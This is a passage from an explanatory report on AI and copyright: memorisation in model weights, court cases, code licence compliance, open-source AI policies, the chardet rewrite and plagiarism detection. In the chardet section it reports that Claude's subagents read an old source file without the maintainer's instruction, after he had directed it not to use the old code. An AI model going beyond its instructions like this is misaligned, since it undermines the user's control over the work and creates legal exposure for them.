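However, a notice could disappear before training, for instance during deduplication. The programmers also tried to argue that the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data, but Miller declined to consider this "input" theory because they had forfeited it. The news publishers in New York similarly argue that OpenAI designed its text-extraction tools to strip copyright information from articles.

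Proof that a developer removed notices may not be enough, because the statute also requires a link to infringement, such as an intention to conceal it. Two days after his main ruling in *Kadrey*, Chhabria (2025) reasoned that a company cannot intend to assist infringement if its intended use is fair and it believes so. The fair use ruling can therefore also decide the claim about notices.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves the programmers with two breach-of-contract claims, which were not part of the appeal. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it in another case against the music publishers' DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

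### Whether the weights are a copy

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. A hard drive that holds a model's weights is a material object, so the dispute is about whether a memorised book is fixed in it.

American courts had not yet faced this question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026. They had rejected claims that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data, but those claims did not depend on whether the model had memorised any particular work. Courts had also considered the copies that developers make to train a model, but those are files separate from the model.

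Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. The Munich court found copies of song lyrics in ChatGPT's models, while the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Differences in the evidence partly explain the results. In the Munich case, GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its pictures, and argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it.

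Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. The strongest technical support is that Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of a *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words, which could not have supplied the rest. The lack of readable sentences in the weights does not rule out a copy, since a compressed file also needs software to turn it back into text.

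The comparison between a model and a compressed file is weaker for works that the model reproduces only in part or only sometimes. Decompressing a file always gives the same result, but a chatbot may produce a passage once in a thousand attempts. Because a model memorises some works and not others, a court would also have to decide the question separately for each work, and perhaps for each passage.

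Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a practical approach and find a copy only if the work is easy to extract. They consider the likely result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Cooper helped write both papers, but this one addresses a different question by predicting what courts will do under existing law. Lemley has represented the defendants in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and a case against Stability AI, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

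It is hard to decide what counts as straightforward. In the tests on Llama 3.1 70B, about 96% of *Harry Potter* lay in passages that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing when prompted with the text just before them. A passage with a 0.1% chance takes about 2,300 attempts to have a 90% chance of appearing at least once. Only 43.3% of the book lay in passages with at least a 50% chance, which need no more than four attempts to reach the same 90%. A court could find that the model contains almost all of the novel or less than half of it, depending on how many attempts the court considers reasonable.

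The answer also depends on who is extracting the text. Because instruction training can suppress much of the memorised text, the base model might be a copy of a book under a practical test even if the chatbot made from it is not. A practical test may be a sensible way to judge a public service, but it is an odd way to decide what a model file contains, because a company could make extraction harder by adding a filter without changing the model's weights.

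Microsoft objects that people infer memorisation from a model's outputs rather than observe it in the model. This is partly true, since every test runs the model in some way. But inference is normal in science, and here it is strong. The probability tests found almost no sign of memorisation for books published after training, and no one has offered another plausible explanation for a near-exact copy of a whole novel.

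Microsoft's objection works better against weak evidence, such as matches of five words or lines quoted on hundreds of websites. It also has merit when a plaintiff assumes a model has memorised a book merely because the book was in the training data.

A finding that the weights are a copy would not settle an American case, because the copy might be fair use. But it would widen the dispute considerably, because every download of an open-weight model would make another copy of the memorised works, even if the person who downloaded it never prompted the model to produce them.

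### Why a low output rate doesn't answer every claim

Plaintiffs and defendants often cite different numbers because they are arguing about different acts of copying.

| Claim | What it turns on | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An answer infringes copyright | Whether that answer contains enough protected text | The answer itself |
| The model is a copy | Whether someone can reproduce the work from the weights | Extraction and probability tests on that work |
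| Training was not fair use | Partly whether the outputs replace the original | Rates of copying in ordinary use |
| The company removed a copyright notice | Whether someone took it from an existing copy | Records of how the company prepared its data |

A low rate of copying in a chatbot's output is a good argument that the chatbot does not replace newspapers or novels. A low rate does not prove that the weights contain none of them, since a memorised book stays there even if no user ever asks for it. Recovering much of a book from a model can show that the weights contain it, but not that any customer has read a page of it. A chatbot with web search could also copy articles every day without having memorised any.

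The number of works copied affects how much a case is worth more than whether a plaintiff can bring one. A single answer may infringe if it contains enough protected expression, although a court might decide that 29 or 43 words of a news article are too few. US law allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, however often the defendant copied it. The 24 matches in the ChatGPT logs come from at most 24 articles, so the minimum for them would be no more than $18,000. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found 6.3 million of their articles in the training data. If training on them were infringement and the court accepted the publishers' argument that damages run per article, the minimum would be about $4.7 billion. This helps explain why both sides argue so much about training, and why OpenAI wants the court to judge training by what ChatGPT's users see.

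*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) supports neither party but agrees that courts should judge how transformative a model is by its outputs under realistic conditions. Under this approach, copying does not replace the original if it never communicates the author's expression to a new audience. Log counts are also stronger evidence under this approach than the publishers' largest laboratory test, which did not use the public version of ChatGPT.

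Realistic conditions differ between models, though. Someone who downloads Llama can choose the prompts and the sampling method, fine-tune the model and run it without a filter. Extraction tests on open-weight models are therefore much closer to what their users can do, even if few would try to recover a novel.

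## What the findings mean for licence compliance and plagiarism

Few copied functions or paragraphs reach a court. More often, a company has to decide whether it can release a program, or a university has to decide whether an essay needs more references. For these decisions, the rate of copying per function or per answer matters less than the number of copies in the whole program or essay.

### From a rate to a number of matches

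Suppose 1% of the functions an AI assistant generates closely match licensed code, and each match is independent of the others. A project with 500 generated functions would contain five matches on average. Each function has a 99% chance of not matching, so the chance of no matches in the project is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the chance of at least one is about 99.3%.

Lower rates change the picture considerably:

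| Share of functions that match | Expected matches in 500 functions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |

Several leading models copied about 1% of the functions in LiCoEval, but its prompts make copying more likely than everyday programming does. Output filters also block some copies before anyone sees them. Some of the remaining copies, such as a standard list of imports, will be too short or too conventional for copyright to protect.

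A coding agent that writes whole modules may produce 5,000 functions instead of 500, which at a match rate of only 0.1% would raise the average number of matches from 0.5 to five. Scanners also miss copies, either because the agent has changed the code or because the source isn't in their index. A clean scan of 500 functions therefore doesn't rule out copying. Even if 0.6% of functions contained copies that the scanner could detect, about one such scan in twenty would find none.

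The assumption that matches are independent also matters, because an assistant that copies one function from a project may go on to copy its neighbours. If matches always came in groups of five, the average would still be five per 500 functions, but the chance of at least one match would fall to about 63%.

Most of the matches would probably come from permissively licensed code. Copyleft functions made up about 6% of the copies in LiCoEval. At that share, the project with five expected matches would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one copyleft function.

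### What to do about a match

Someone who finds a match has to work out whether copyright protects the matching code, and then where that code came from. The same function may appear in many repositories under different licences, so the first search result may not be the original. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises programmers to check the repository and its licence file rather than rely on an assistant's statement that code is "MIT" or free to use. The models in LiCoEval named the correct licence for only two of 25 copyleft copies, which supports this advice.

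If the code has a permissive licence, the problem is usually easy to fix. Under the MIT licence, the company can keep the function if it includes the original copyright notice and the licence text, for example in a list of third-party notices shipped with the product. It can still sell the product and keep the rest of the code secret.

If a company distributes a program containing GPL code, the licence extends to the whole program, so adding a notice is not enough. The company can release the program under the GPL, ask the copyright owner for a separate licence, or remove the copied function and write a new one. Just renaming its variables would not be safe, because the result could still be a copy. Removing the function doesn't undo a breach in copies customers already have. Taylor Wessing lists damages, injunctions and product recalls among the possible consequences, and recommends that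 companies prepare a procedure for such cases.

The MIT licence and the GPL both let people pass on code on the condition that they keep its copyright notices, so leaving out a notice can breach either licence. Even a company that publishes its whole program under the GPL can be in breach if it omits the original author's notice. This duty comes from the licence, so it does not depend on the separate American rule against removing notices, on which the programmers lost their appeal in *Doe v. GitHub*.

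Taylor Wessing also points out that code written purely by AI may have no copyright in the United States, so its user may have nothing to license. But the original author's copyright still covers any function the AI copied.

### Scanner figures and company sales

Licence problems often surface when a company is for sale, because the buyer may have the company's code scanned. Communications of the ACM's *Protect Your Code Against Licensing Risks* cites a 2025 study by Black Duck, which sells such scans. The study found open-source code in 99% of the company sales and mergers it audited, and licence conflicts in 85%.

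The article uses these figures to warn startups about AI coding tools, but they don't measure copying by AI. They cover all open-source components, including those that programmers added themselves. Black Duck would have to separate generated code from the rest and trace each conflict to its source to show how much AI contributes. The percentage is also high because it counts every deal with at least one conflict, and a large product has many chances to contain one.

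Black Duck and law firms that advise on licence conflicts both have a commercial interest in making those conflicts look common. Even so, Steve Argentieri, a lawyer quoted in the article, thinks open-source code now probably presents "more practical deal risk than legal risk", partly because tools such as Copilot have added protections. For example, a buyer might delay a purchase over a function whose author would never have sued.

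Uptech, a software developer, uses AI for prototypes but not for the code it ships, according to Communications of the ACM. Taylor Wessing suggests a less strict rule, under which companies would review and scan every non-trivial AI snippet as they would third-party code.

### What developers think

In *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) surveyed 574 developers in early 2024 and found that many saw using AI-generated code as similar to using other existing code. The developers disagreed about who should own the generated code and whether anyone should be compensated for it. One weakness of the comparison with existing code is that AI assistants don't supply the licence file that usually comes with code from a repository.

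Legal worries kept few respondents from using the tools. Of the 554 who were familiar with AI code generation, 497 had made it part of their work. Only eight of the other 57 gave legal risk as a reason. Another 32 respondents worked for organisations that banned the tools. Ten of them thought legal concerns were behind the ban, and twelve mentioned the risk of leaking confidential information.

The survey by Stalnaker and colleagues probably understates legal concern among developers. They invited about 30,700 people who had shown an interest in AI coding projects on GitHub, so developers who avoid the tools on principle were less likely to receive an invitation. Fewer than 2% of those invited completed the survey, which took place before coding agents became common.

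### Rules for open-source projects

Open-source projects have a different problem because they accept code from strangers and redistribute it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 AI policies, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-generated code and 14.9% forbid it, despite the publicity about bans. Almost half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% make the human contributor responsible for the result.

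Many of the restrictions have little to do with copying. Maintainers complain mostly about the time they spend reviewing poor contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, examined 67 projects and identified seven areas of concern, one of which was copyright, licensing and the origin of code. That concern is prominent in several of the strictest policies:

- NetBSD, an operating system, presumes that code from a language model is "tainted". According to Linuxiac's *NetBSD’s New Policy*, this means that its copyright is unclear and that it doesn't fit the project's licensing goals.
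- Gentoo, a version of Linux, forbids contributions made with AI tools. Its policy, which zyxhere (2025) quotes on a mailing list, cites copyright, ethical and quality concerns.
- QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, declined all AI-generated code because the licence status of such code had no settled legal basis.

These projects do not base their bans on a measured rate of copying. QEMU's contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit each patch, and they can't tell from a low average rate whether a particular patch contains copied code. Human contributors can also submit code they have copied themselves, and projects have always had to trust them not to.

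In May 2026, a QEMU developer proposed relaxing the ban. Bonzini (2026), in *QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions*, wrote that the legal question was still open but that the balance of risk had shifted, partly because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. A revised proposal, QEMU's *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, would allow mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. The length limit should reduce the risk of copying, since a short fix to existing code leaves little room for somebody else's work. Some risk remains, because LiCoEval's standard for copying covers functions of just over ten lines.

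Other projects allow AI but leave the legal question to the contributor. Contributors to the media player mpv must confirm that they can submit the code under the project's licence, and contributors to the data-transfer tool curl are expected to make sure that no unlicensed code gets in. But they have no reliable way to check whether AI-generated code meets these requirements, because they can't search the training data of most models.

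Disclosure rules can make copying easier to repair later, although they don't detect it. If a model turns out to reproduce a particular project, maintainers can look for the contributions it helped to write, as long as the record names the model. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* ask contributors to record the system, its version and how they used it, and to keep their prompts. Practice varies widely. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring model names, to avoid giving software companies free advertising, and the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any tag that lists an AI as co-author.

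Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, considers a copyleft licence the safest choice for AI-assisted work, because the widely used models have trained on a lot of copyleft code. Using one would help if a model had copied code under a compatible copyleft licence, but some copyleft licences are incompatible with one another. It also would not supply a missing copyright notice.

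### The chardet rewrite

Copying is harder to judge when someone uses AI to replace a whole program, as in the dispute over chardet's move from the LGPL to the MIT licence. The maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rewrote the library with Anthropic's Claude in five days. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports that the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library and that the original author, Mark Pilgrim, rejects the new licence.

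In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard acknowledges that the process was not a true clean-room rewrite, in which the people writing the new program never see the old one. Claude had trained on chardet and could describe much of its design from memory, though it made mistakes and invented some names. Blanchard started with an empty repository and told Claude not to use the old code, but he directed it to a few old files that he had largely written himself. After the new detection code was complete, Claude's subagents also read all 567 lines of another old file, without his instruction.

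To show that the result was independent, Blanchard compared the versions with JPlag and with Copydetect, which uses the same winnowing method as MOSS.

| Versions compared | Tool | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | JPlag | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | JPlag | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 (the rewrite) | JPlag | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 (the rewrite) | Copydetect | 3.30% | 59.21% |

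Average similarity scores can mislead. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code, and Blanchard agrees that it was still a derived work, but its average similarity to version 5.2.0 was only 3.30% because he had added so much other code. The highest score is more informative, but it can also mislead, since the 59.21% comes from a three-line start-up file like those in most Python packages.

A 10% match between the old and new versions of the main detector file deserves more attention. Both versions contain a table of equivalent encodings. Anyone may be able to derive it from the published standards, as Blanchard says, but his own log records that the subagents had read a table of encoding names in the old file, so Claude may not have derived it independently. The table is a tiny part of the program, and copyright may not protect it.

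Blanchard also used Git, the software that records a project's changes, to look for surviving lines by Pilgrim, and found none among the 3,931 lines of the new version. Git can detect lines that someone has moved or copied, but it would attribute a reworded line to the person who reworded it.

All three measures compare the text of the programs, although Blanchard calls the measures independent. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, although most people would consider it derived from the original. Moumoula and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments with coding agents. The low scores are therefore good evidence against word-for-word copying, but weak evidence that the new program is independent of the original.

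Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is more persuasive. The old program ran many detectors side by side, each with its own running score. The new one sends the text through twelve stages that each either give an answer or narrow the list of candidates. The difference matters because a US court can compare the structure of two programs as well as their text.

Some critics object to the process regardless of the resulting design. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL and LGPL, says there is "nothing 'clean'" about a model that has trained on the code it is rewriting, according to Taylor Wessing. That training made copying possible, but anyone who claims that chardet 7 is a derived work still has to show what original material remains in it. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, says that as far as he knows nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any such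 material, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026).

The question remains open. Software Freedom Conservancy is analysing the case, and bkuhn, who leads that work, advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer. Some companies may not know they need to, because the standard installation tool updated the library automatically. Blanchard has since relicensed chardet under 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions.

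Concern about similar rewrites has led Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's newer Macs, to change its licence. In November 2026 the project announced a move from the MIT licence to the GPL, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). The Russian news item *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026) reports that makers of commercial clones had published Asahi's work without credit or had used AI tools to rewrite it and hide the borrowing. Publishing it without the copyright notice already breached the MIT licence. The GPL adds a duty to share the source code, but it applies to an AI rewrite only if the rewrite counts as a derived work, a question that remains open after the chardet rewrite.

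### Plagiarism without matching words

Most writers who use chatbots for essays and articles will never receive a long copied passage. In the 2024 tests by Aerni and colleagues, one answer in 10,000 contained a copied run of at least about 170 words. At that rate, a student who uses 40 chatbot answers in a year has a 0.4% chance of receiving such a passage. At a university with 20,000 such students, that would still amount to about 80 passages a year, some of them harmless quotations.

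These figures cover only part of plagiarism, which also includes using ideas or paraphrases without credit. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why a medieval town declined. The chatbot gives one historian's unusual explanation in different words, without naming the historian, and the student puts it in an essay. No sentence matches anything in print, but the historian would have good reason to complain. The AI-written research proposals that closely followed earlier papers in new terminology were a more serious case of the same problem.

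A student who adds a note such as "written with the help of ChatGPT" discloses how they produced the text, but not whose explanation it contains. Asking the chatbot for a source may help if the student reads the source and checks that it contains the argument.

Software that detects AI writing can't settle the matter either. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, typically from statistical patterns such as how predictable the words are. It doesn't compare the passage with earlier works. A plagiarism checker does make that comparison, but mostly finds shared wording. If both tools worked perfectly, they would give these results:

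| What the student hands in | Plagiarism checker | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| A page copied from an old book | Match, if the book is in its index | Human |
| AI prose that makes only commonplace points | No match | AI |
| An AI paraphrase of a historian's argument | No match | AI |
| The student's own paraphrase of that argument, without credit | No match | Human |

The detector gives the same result for the commonplace AI prose and the uncredited argument, although only the argument takes a particular person's idea. It also clears both texts that the student plagiarised without AI. Real detectors make mistakes too, and one that relies on predictability may classify a famous human text as AI writing, because a model that has memorised the text can easily predict every word.

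A university may want to know whether a student used AI, for example because the assignment was meant to test the student's writing. But finding a borrowed argument requires comparing the essay's ideas with earlier work, and a reader who knows the field is usually the best person to do that, as was the case with the AI-written research proposals.
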